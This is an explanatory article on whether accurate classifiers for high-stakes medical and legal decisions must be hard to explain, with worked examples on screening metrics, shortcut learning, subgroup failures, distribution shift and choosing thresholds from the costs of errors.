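# Accuracy and Explainability in Classifiers for High-Stakes Decisions

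## What is the claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to a category. For example, it might label a mammogram "cancer" or "no cancer", a shape ahead of a car "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". Many researchers hold that the most accurate classifiers are also the hardest for people to understand, so a hospital or a carmaker must give up some accuracy to get a model it can understand. This is called the accuracy-explainability trade-off. Explainability covers anything that lets a person see why a model gave a particular output. The claimed trade-off matters most where one wrong output can kill someone, because people there want both few errors and a way to catch those that remain.

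### How a classifier works and how to count its errors

Most classifiers compute a score that rises with the apparent likelihood of the condition. They flag cases that score above a threshold and clear the rest. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. A hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model.

Developers fit the model to a training set of past cases with known answers, then count its errors on a test set of cases not used in the fitting. A flexible model can learn chance patterns in its training cases, and only testing on new cases reveals this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with simulated data in which 20 input features were unrelated to the quantity to predict. The fitted model still relied on several of these features,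 but none of them improved its predictions on test data.

Suppose that 10,000 women attend breast screening and that 80 of them have cancer. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5% then gives these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Cleared | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the classifier flags, 64 of 80. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears, 9,771 of 9,920. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 98.35%. A model that outputs "no cancer" for every woman is correct 9,920 times, so its accuracy is 99.2%, although it finds no cancers. When a condition is rare, accuracy alone can rank a useless model above a useful one.

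Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. To judge the scores themselves, researchers use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random woman with cancer gets a higher score than a random woman without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 80 × 9,920 = 793,600 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and a model with an AUC of 0.9 ranks nine in ten of them correctly. Results at a single threshold don't determine the AUC. In the table, the 64 women whose cancers were flagged scored higher than the 9,771 healthy women who were cleared (78.8% of the pairs), and the 16 whose cancers were missed scored lower than the 149 healthy women who were flagged (0.3%). The table doesn't show the order of the remaining pairs, so the AUC could be anywhere from about 0.79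 to 0.997.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 500 women a 4% probability of cancer, about 20 of them should have it. A model can be well calibrated without ranking patients well, and the reverse is also true. A model that gives all 10,000 women a probability of 0.8% matches the observed frequency exactly but has an AUC of 0.5. Dividing a well-calibrated model's probabilities by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, but a woman whose risk is 10% would then be given a probability of 1%.

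### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A person can follow how an interpretable model reaches each prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. Two lines each add a point based on the number of prior arrests, one adds a point for prior arrests under local ordinances, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A person with no earlier arrests scores −1 if released at 45 and 1 if released at 20, which correspond to risks of 11.9% and 50%. A score of 4 corresponds to a risk of 95.3%. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, but a judge can redo the sum by hand and see what the rule leaves out, such as how serious the latest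 offence was.

A person cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, has more than 130 inputs and is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. A deep network that reads mammograms is too complex to follow because it passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic that no one could work through by hand.

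After training, a developer can run a second method on the network to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of the mammogram that most affected the score. The heatmap shows a radiologist where the influential pixels are, but not what the network did with them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

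SHAP is a common post-hoc method for tables of patient data. It takes the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average risk, and divides it among the input features. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%: age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1. They distinguish post-hoc methods like SHAP from models that are transparent by design, which include logistic regression, decision trees and rule lists.

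The two kinds of account differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. The five-line score is its own explanation, so it is completely faithful, while the faithfulness of a heatmap or a SHAP breakdown is always in question. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the black box and could replace it, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. The argument establishes that such explanations leave something out, but only tests can show whether the part they keep is wrong for a given patient.

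### Where the claim came from

The best-known early statement of the trade-off comes from the statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*. He divided statisticians into two cultures. He assigned 98% of them to the culture that assumed a simple equation for how the data arose and estimated its coefficients. The rest treated that process as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the smaller culture and accepted what he saw as its drawback, that the most accurate predictors are generally not simple, interpretable functions. He called this the Occam dilemma.

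His evidence was a comparison between single decision trees and random forests. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case. A random forest is a collection of many trees, perhaps 100, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. The forest had the lower test error on all ten data sets. It misclassified 2.9% of cases in a breast cancer set, against 5.9% for the single tree, and 3.4% against 12.4% in a set of letters. The difference was smaller in a diabetes set, where the error rates were 24.2% for the forest and 25.3% for the tree.

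Breiman measured the errors of decision trees and random forests but graded their interpretability by his own judgment, giving trees an A+ and forests an F. The A+ reflected his experience. He had once shown a large tree of court delays to a group of Colorado judges, and afterwards he overheard one say he had always known District N was dragging its feet. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, which is roughly the approach of post-hoc explanation.

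Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected at the time. Rudin (2025) retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Hoadley reported that his interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample, and Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception. Rudin also objects that Breiman's interpretable models were linear models and trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks one split at a time by rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall.

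The chart that many people now associate with the trade-off came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Gunning (2016) presented it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to researchers who might apply for funding from the agency's new programme. It places model types on axes of prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Gunning used it to show the region where DARPA wanted new methods.

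The chart was not based on measurements. Gunning's slides have the word "notional" beside the explainability axis. Gunning and Aha again called it a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), although they also wrote that an inherent tension seemed to exist. The word was still on the chart in Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which looked back on the state of the art of about 2016. Rudin pointed out that neither axis has units and that the figure was not made from data.

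Papers that repeat the claim tend to omit the qualification. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, presents a similar figure and states that higher accuracy generally comes with lower interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* also includes a trade-off chart and states that transparent models can learn only linear associations. That is wrong for decision trees, which lists of transparent models routinely include. A tree can assign the highest risk to the middle of an age range, which a straight line cannot do.

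### Three claims under one name

Arguments about the trade-off often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

One version of the claim is that, for a given task, even the best interpretable model makes more errors than the best black box. Breiman words the claim this way, but his table cannot establish it. A poor result from CART shows that CART failed to find a good tree, and a better tree of the same size may exist. Rudin argues that the claim generally fails where the outcome is partly random given the inputs, as in medicine or credit (a later section covers the theory). She grants that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

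Another claim is about practice, that the interpretable models people build make more errors than the black boxes they build. Breiman's table is good evidence for this claim about the methods of 2001, but more recent comparisons give different results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 drug-research tasks, in which random forests beat the best transparent method by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC on average. It also cites a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. The review calls the gap in the first study modest, but whether a gap in accuracy is modest depends on how common the condition is. In the screening example, the classifier that finds 64 cancers and the model that finds none differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

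The remaining claim is that an interpretable model can match the black box, but only with more expert work. Rudin accepts this, though she calls a necessary loss of accuracy a myth. Constraints on a model's form make a good model harder for the computer to find, someone who knows the field has to construct meaningful features, and many organisations employ nobody trained to do this work. One of Breiman's own projects is an example. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, his team studied the hallmarks of chlorine and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the algorithm to choose from. The resulting decision tree was 95% accurate on both compounds with chlorine and compounds without it.

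The work can also improve predictions. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the interpretable models exposed faults in the data, and repairing them improved performance more than changing the algorithm did. A hospital that tries an off-the-shelf decision tree and finds it less accurate than a random forest has therefore learned something about the second claim but very little about the other two. If only the claim about cost is true, the hospital can avoid the trade-off by having its analysts spend more time on the model.

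### Measuring explainability

The simplest measure is size: the number of terms in a score, rules in a list or leaves in a tree. Rudin builds it into the search for a model, which minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

The number λ sets the penalty for each term added to a model. With λ = 0.01, an extra term has to remove errors on at least 1% of the training cases to justify its inclusion. For the 10,000 screened women, that penalty would rule out every useful model. Always answering "no cancer" misclassifies only 80 women, or 0.8%, so no added term could remove the required 100 errors. A developer would have to set λ far lower or count a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. The apparent loss of accuracy from using a simpler model therefore depends partly on how the developer counts errors.

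Size is also useful only for comparing models of the same kind. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counts non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, but declines to compare the two because there is no consensus on how to rank different kinds of model. Even within one kind, size does not measure whether an explanation is correct. *Clarity* (2026) examines image classifiers that first detect named concepts in a photograph and then classify from them. Such a model could score well on size with a short list of wrong concepts. In two examples of bird photographs, the most accurate model activated many concepts that did not match the human annotations, while another used a small set that mostly did.

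The alternative is to measure explainability by testing people. Gunning's plan for the DARPA programme listed four measures: users' ratings of clarity, their ability to predict what the system would do, their performance on a task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Gunning and Aha insisted on such experiments, with some users receiving explanations and others none. However, the results apply only to the people tested, because a cardiologist and a patient will not find the same model equally clear.

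*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) presents a narrower instrument, with which people rate how well they understand each input feature and why it should bear on the outcome. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used these ratings to select the five best-understood features from the ten most predictive. Classification performance stayed high on both data sets. They did not test whether users understood the resulting explanations better, and their raters were a convenience sample, not the people who would receive the explanations.

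Without an agreed scale for explainability, a chart with one point per model type cannot be right. "Decision tree" covers both a tree with five leaves and a tree with 200 conditions, and Molnar and colleagues note that even a linear model becomes hard to read once it has many features and interactions. Anyone can plot error against the number of terms for one kind of model, but putting a ten-term score and a ten-node tree on the same axis requires deciding which is easier to follow, and for whom. Rossberg and colleagues report that sceptics of the trade-off attribute the weak evidence for it to this missing measurement. The sceptics face the same problem, because nobody can show that accuracy stays the same as explainability increases without a way to measure explainability. Researchers can still compare the error of a specific interpretable model with that of a specific black box on the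 same test cases.

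## Why can a model that does well on test data fail on an individual case?

Comparing two classifiers on the same test cases shows which one makes fewer errors on average, but not which patients the remaining errors will affect. A model that does well on average can still make a serious mistake, called an outlier error, about one patient or one rare kind of patient. Outlier errors have several causes, and the standard test on new cases rules out only overfitting.

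### What a test on new cases rules out

An overfitted model relies on chance patterns in its training cases, such as a scratch that appears on the mammograms of five women with cancer. These patterns don't hold in new cases, so the model makes more errors on new cases than on its training cases. A developer who compares the two error rates will notice the difference.

The comparison works only if nothing about the test cases influenced the training. Developers sometimes break this rule by accident. For example, an MRI examination produces many neighbouring slices, and splitting them at random puts near-copies of the same image into both the training and test sets. According to *More slices, less truth*, studies that split images at random usually have an accuracy above 95%, while those that test on patients not used in training have 60% to 90%.

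Even a good result on a clean test guarantees only average performance on future cases from the same source as the training data, according to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The guarantee doesn't cover any particular group of patients, or patients from anywhere else.

### Averages hide subgroups

Suppose that 95% of cancers are of a common type, which a classifier finds with a sensitivity of 92%, and that 5% are of a rare type, which it finds with a sensitivity of 30%. Among 1,000 cancers, the results are:

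| | Cancers | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Rare type | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 889 | 111 | 88.9% |

The overall sensitivity is only about three percentage points below the figure for the common type, yet if a woman has the rare type, the classifier has a 70% chance of missing her cancer. Training does little to correct this, because most training methods minimise average error. Doubling the sensitivity for the rare type to 60% would raise the overall figure by 1.5 points, about as much as raising the sensitivity for the common type from 92% to 93.6%.

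Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means that the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which a model may do much worse than its average. One of their examples was a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all the fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. These percentages imply that the network missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical. It missed almost none of the severely displaced fractures, which a doctor would be least likely to overlook.

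The same team found a larger gap in a chest X-ray network whose overall AUC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the errors and found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated cases, which are usually harmless, rather than untreated cases, which can be fatal.

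Nobody can measure sensitivity in a subgroup without first identifying the subgroup. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one. They can also review a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may not recognise the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping cases automatically by the network's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. In a set of limb X-rays, 29% of cases in one group and 26% in the other had metal implants, so the method would not have drawn attention to implants.

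*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subgroup separately, which requires records of who belongs to each one. Such tests can reveal large differences in error rates. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that, in a set of 6,800 eye images, the share of retinopathy cases a model missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and by 3 points between men and women.

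Hospital records don't contain every relevant attribute. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that dividing test cases by recorded attributes misses subgroups that differ only in properties of the image signal. Grouping cases automatically by a network's internal features can miss them too, because training pushes the network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, and this may include the difference that would identify the subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that clinically important failures don't always match the attributes available to developers. Even a hospital that measures performance in every subgroup it knows about therefore can't show that there are no others.

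### Shortcuts pass the test

The chest drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but isn't reliably linked to the condition. A clean test doesn't reveal a shortcut if the test cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases, because the shortcut works there too and relying on it raises the model's test score.

An early study measured how much a shortcut can add to a score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana result was wide (0.745 to 0.885) because the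 data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% in those from the NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If we pair each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, in about 73% of the pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the model orders them correctly. In about 25%, both patients come from the same institution, and half of those pairs would be ordered correctly by chance. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

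A network can apply such a rule because it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both institutions. The pneumonia network also did much worse when they tested it on X-rays from only one institution, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

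They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each institution and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one group the two institutions had equal rates, and in others one institution had about ten times the rate of the other. The tenfold difference improved the AUC on new cases from the same institutions, but not on cases from Indiana. Because only the rates differed between the groups, this is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

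In an extreme case during the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. Their network did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

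Heatmaps suggested that the network was using the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray, whose style differed between the two sources. To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the network's output more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression, but performance still dropped at least as much on outside data. Because the regression took its inputs from a deep network, the result shows that a simple final step doesn't protect against shortcuts in the inputs, but not how a fully interpretable model would have behaved.

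Testing at another hospital is a stricter check, but it isn't conclusive. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the Spanish data as well. A model that used position would keep some of its advantage there, so even the lower score overstated its ability to recognise the disease.

Researchers still assemble data in this way. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports the accuracy of several retinal classifiers, including one with 93.5%, and then an audit of the images. All the diabetic retinopathy images came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, while the images of six other classes came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only the width was correct for 11,221 of the 11,223 images. Testing a model on these images therefore could not show whether it recognises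 the disease or the collection.

Tables of patient records contain shortcuts too: in one pneumonia data set, patients with asthma died less often because they received more intensive care.

### Equally accurate models disagree about individuals

Models trained on the same data don't always learn the same shortcut, and they often fail on different patients. Two models that are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question may be wrong about the same 10% of patients, or about two groups with no overlap, in which case they disagree about 20% of all patients. Their test scores are the same in both cases.

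D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, rather than on the data.

To test this, the researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers then tried them on 287 photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The ten AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test set, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The standard test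 would not have helped a clinic with the new camera choose between them.

Larger groups of networks for everyday photographs gave the same result. Across 50 networks, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the usual test and 2.4 points when the researchers pixelated the same photographs. The evidence for skin diagnosis was weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied noticeably among ten networks, but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, and sampling noise could account for the variation on the other skin types they examined.

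Models can also disagree about ordinary cases from a familiar source, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each kind of image and each network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They counted a case as unstable if the 50 networks did not all give the same answer. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The breast ultrasound data set had only 546 training images. Two randomly chosen networks would also disagree less often than 50% of the time, because a single different answer among the 50 networks was enough to make a case unstable.

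The test scores were a poor guide to which network to use. For one design, accuracy on the breast ultrasound images differed by up to 16 percentage points between networks, but with only 156 test images, even this difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' main method. Comparing the networks case by case showed more significant differences, but in every data set the best network was still not significantly better than some of the others. Networks that scored high on one held-out set often scored low on another.

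Lockfisch and colleagues found that predictive multiplicity depended mainly on a model's accuracy rather than its complexity. On breast ultrasound, a larger network increased average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable cases by 12.8 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. Simple models can also disagree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) cites a 2005 comparison of logistic regressions for heart attack patients, in which equally valid models differed in their predictions of death.

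Models with similar accuracy don't necessarily disagree about individual cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained interpretable models to predict reoffending and found many with similar accuracy but different coefficients. These models agreed about individual prisoners substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. Researchers call a group of near-equal models a Rashomon set. The existence of such a set doesn't show how many people would receive a different prediction from another model. To find out, a developer has to train several models and count the people whose predictions differ.

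### Patients and equipment change

A model's average can also become wrong when conditions in use differ from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of patients. If the rare cancer in the earlier example made up 30% of cancers at another hospital instead of 5%, the overall sensitivity there would be 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 30%, or 73.4%, even though the model would be just as good at finding each type as before. With a new camera or a new population, its performance on each type may change too, because the training data included no such images.

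Mirai is a deep learning model that uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next five years. It has performed very differently in different places. Researchers usually report its performance as a concordance index, the probability that, of two women, the one who develops cancer sooner has the higher predicted risk. As with the AUC, 0.5 is chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia et al., 2025) reports values of 0.76 to 0.81 for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

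*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Mirai on the mammograms of 3,110 women at a private hospital in Mexico, 76 of whom later developed cancer. The concordance index was 0.63 overall, but 0.55, close to chance, for the 685 women whose mammograms came from IMS machines. Earlier evaluations had mainly used Hologic machines. Only 11 of the cancers were in the IMS group, and the 95% confidence interval for that group's index ran from 0.41 to 0.69, so the study can't establish that the make of machine affects Mirai's performance.

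The lower index means that the highest scores identify a smaller share of the women who develop cancer. In data from Massachusetts General Hospital, where the model originated, the 10% of women with the highest scores included 41.5% of those who developed cancer within five years. In Mexico, women in roughly the top 10% had 2.7 times the risk of the others, which implies that they accounted for about 18 of the 76 cancers, or 24%. A hospital that offered extra scans only to this group would have missed most of the women who later developed cancer.

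Mirai predicted the number of cancers in Mexico accurately (the actual number was 0.99 times the prediction), but it was much less able to identify which women would develop cancer. An administrator who looked only at calibration would not have noticed this problem.

The population may not explain the whole fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. Mirai does much better when a cancer is already visible, and the Mexican study excluded mammograms that were highly suspicious for cancer. Only four of its 76 cancers appeared within a year. Avendano and colleagues cite an earlier validation in five countries that left out recently diagnosed cancers and obtained indices of 0.69 to 0.78.

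*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* (Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the timing of a mammogram matters. This English study used two mammograms from each of 3,386 women, half of whom had cancer at the second one. Mirai's AUC was 0.89 on the mammograms from the time of diagnosis but 0.67 on those from three years earlier, even though all came from Hologic machines. The researchers also matched the women by age, so age differences could not help the model. The Mexican result is therefore good evidence that a hospital can't rely on an AUC measured elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Mirai works worse for Mexican women in particular.

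### Rare cases are too few to learn from or to test on

In the screening example from the previous section, 80 of 10,000 women had cancer. If 5% of cancers are of a rare type, only four of these women have it. A training method can learn little from four cases, whether the model is interpretable or a black box. The size penalty that keeps a scoring rule short makes this worse. A term that found all four cancers would correct errors on only 0.04% of cases, so a penalty of even 0.1% per term would exclude it.

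Four cases are also too few for a test. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of a certain kind of case and that a test contains n independent cases of this kind. The probability that the test shows no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest failure rate that remains compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

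p ≈ 3/n.

If a model misses none of n test cases, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its true miss rate at about 3/n. The hip fracture network found all 192 moderately displaced fractures in the test data, so its true miss rate for those could be as high as about 1.6%. If it had also found all 38 subtle fractures, its miss rate for those could still have been almost 8%. The approximation is too rough for four cases, but the exact formula gives 53%, so a model that found all four women with the rare cancer might still miss half of such cancers in the long run.

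By the same rule, showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of the rare cancers requires a test that includes about 300 of them, with no misses. Only one woman in 2,500 has the rare cancer, so a developer would need data on about 750,000 women from an ordinary screening population. Developers can avoid this by deliberately collecting rare cases from many hospitals, but only for types of case they already know to look for.

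The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a study of rare neurological diseases, reports no errors on its internal test set but warns against trusting this result. The researchers had removed exact duplicate files, but they had no patient identifiers, so slices from one patient could have been in both the training and test sets. Slices from one patient are also not independent evidence. If 300 test images came from only ten patients, and the model always classified a patient's slices either all correctly or all incorrectly, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 26%, not 1%.

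### Some errors are not defects of the model

Even a model trained perfectly on unlimited data would make errors if the inputs did not determine the outcome. Suppose that 100 patients have identical values for every input and that 30 of them develop cancer. A classifier has to give all 100 the same answer, so it is wrong about at least 30. Statisticians call the model with the lowest possible expected error the Bayes optimal predictor, and its remaining error is irreducible. Lockfisch and colleagues note that nobody can construct this predictor in practice because it requires full knowledge of how the data arise. It is therefore impossible to say exactly how much of a real model's error is irreducible. The irreducible error also depends on which inputs are available. Adding a blood test, for example, might separate the 30 patients from the other 70.

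Part of Mirai's error is probably of this kind. On mammograms taken three years before diagnosis, Santeramo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.74 for cancers that were at least 30 mm at detection and 0.64 for those below 10 mm. They suggest that some of the small cancers did not yet exist at the earlier screening. No model can find a tumour in an image taken before the tumour began to grow, although it may find signs of a higher risk.

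Other apparent errors come from wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a set of limb X-rays, each labeled "normal" or "abnormal". When a radiologist reviewed the images, 92% of those with fractures had the label "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease did. The researchers suspect that doctors often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Many diseased joints in its training data were labeled "normal", which may partly explain the lower score, but the signs of the disease are also subtle.

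Wrong labels can make a test score too low or too high. Suppose a cancer registry omits eight of the 80 cancers among the 10,000 screened women. A perfect classifier would flag all 80 women, and the test would count eight of them as false alarms. A classifier that reproduced the registry's omissions would get a perfect score while missing eight women with cancer.

Comparing models doesn't establish why they fail on a particular case. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that their networks consistently misclassified, and attribute these errors to biases the networks share. But wrong labels or missing information could produce the same pattern. To find out which explanation applies to a given patient, someone has to re-examine the case with better evidence than the model had, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

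## What do classification errors cost in cancer screening?

Evidence that a screening programme missed a breast cancer often comes months later, when a doctor finds the cancer. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one is called an interval cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each mammogram.

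### What follows a miss or a false alarm

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that interval cancers are more aggressive than cancers found at screening, have a higher death rate and more often need invasive treatment. Misread mammograms don't account for all of this difference, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between two screens even when every image is read correctly. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) summarises a review from the University of California, Los Angeles, which separates interval cancers that were invisible on the previous mammogram from those that had left subtle signs. Better reading could have led to earlier diagnosis only in the second group.

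After a false alarm, the clinic recalls a healthy woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists the consequences as anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary procedures, some of them invasive. In the example of 10,000 women, 149 of the 213 women flagged had false alarms.

Screening can also do harm when the classifier is right. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled a woman, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. She gets treatment she didn't need, but she still counts as a correctly flagged case. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone whose cancer they find. Researchers can only estimate the number, by comparing groups of women.

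### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A hospital that can put a relative cost on each kind of error can work out where to set the threshold. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a needless recall, both measured against the correct decision for that woman. Suppose that a well-calibrated model gives a woman a probability p of having cancer. If the clinic recalls her, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it clears her, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The two are equal when p has the value t for which

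(1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN,

which gives

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Recalling a woman does less harm on average than clearing her only when her probability of cancer is above a threshold, t. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, t is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 200 times as bad, t is about 0.5%. A threshold of 50% is right only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad.

The formula depends on calibration. If a clinic's model understates every risk, the clinic will clear some women it should recall. The ratio of 50 is a value judgment that cannot be settled with data, and two women could reasonably disagree about it. Using one figure for all misses is also a simplification, since missing a fast-growing tumour does far more harm than missing one that could have waited safely until the next screen.

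The same ratio gives a way to score a classifier, called net benefit. Count each cancer found as 1 and subtract a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty is C_FP / C_FN, which equals t / (1 − t). If TP is the number of cancers found, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of women, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

In the example, TP is 64, FP is 149 and n is 10,000. With a ratio of 50, the net benefit is 0.0064 − 0.0149 × 0.02, or about 0.0061, the same as finding 61 cancers per 10,000 women with no false alarms. The model that always outputs "no cancer" has a net benefit of zero, although it is more accurate than the classifier. Recalling all 10,000 women would find all 80 cancers but cause 9,920 false alarms, for a net benefit of −0.0118, which is worse than not screening.

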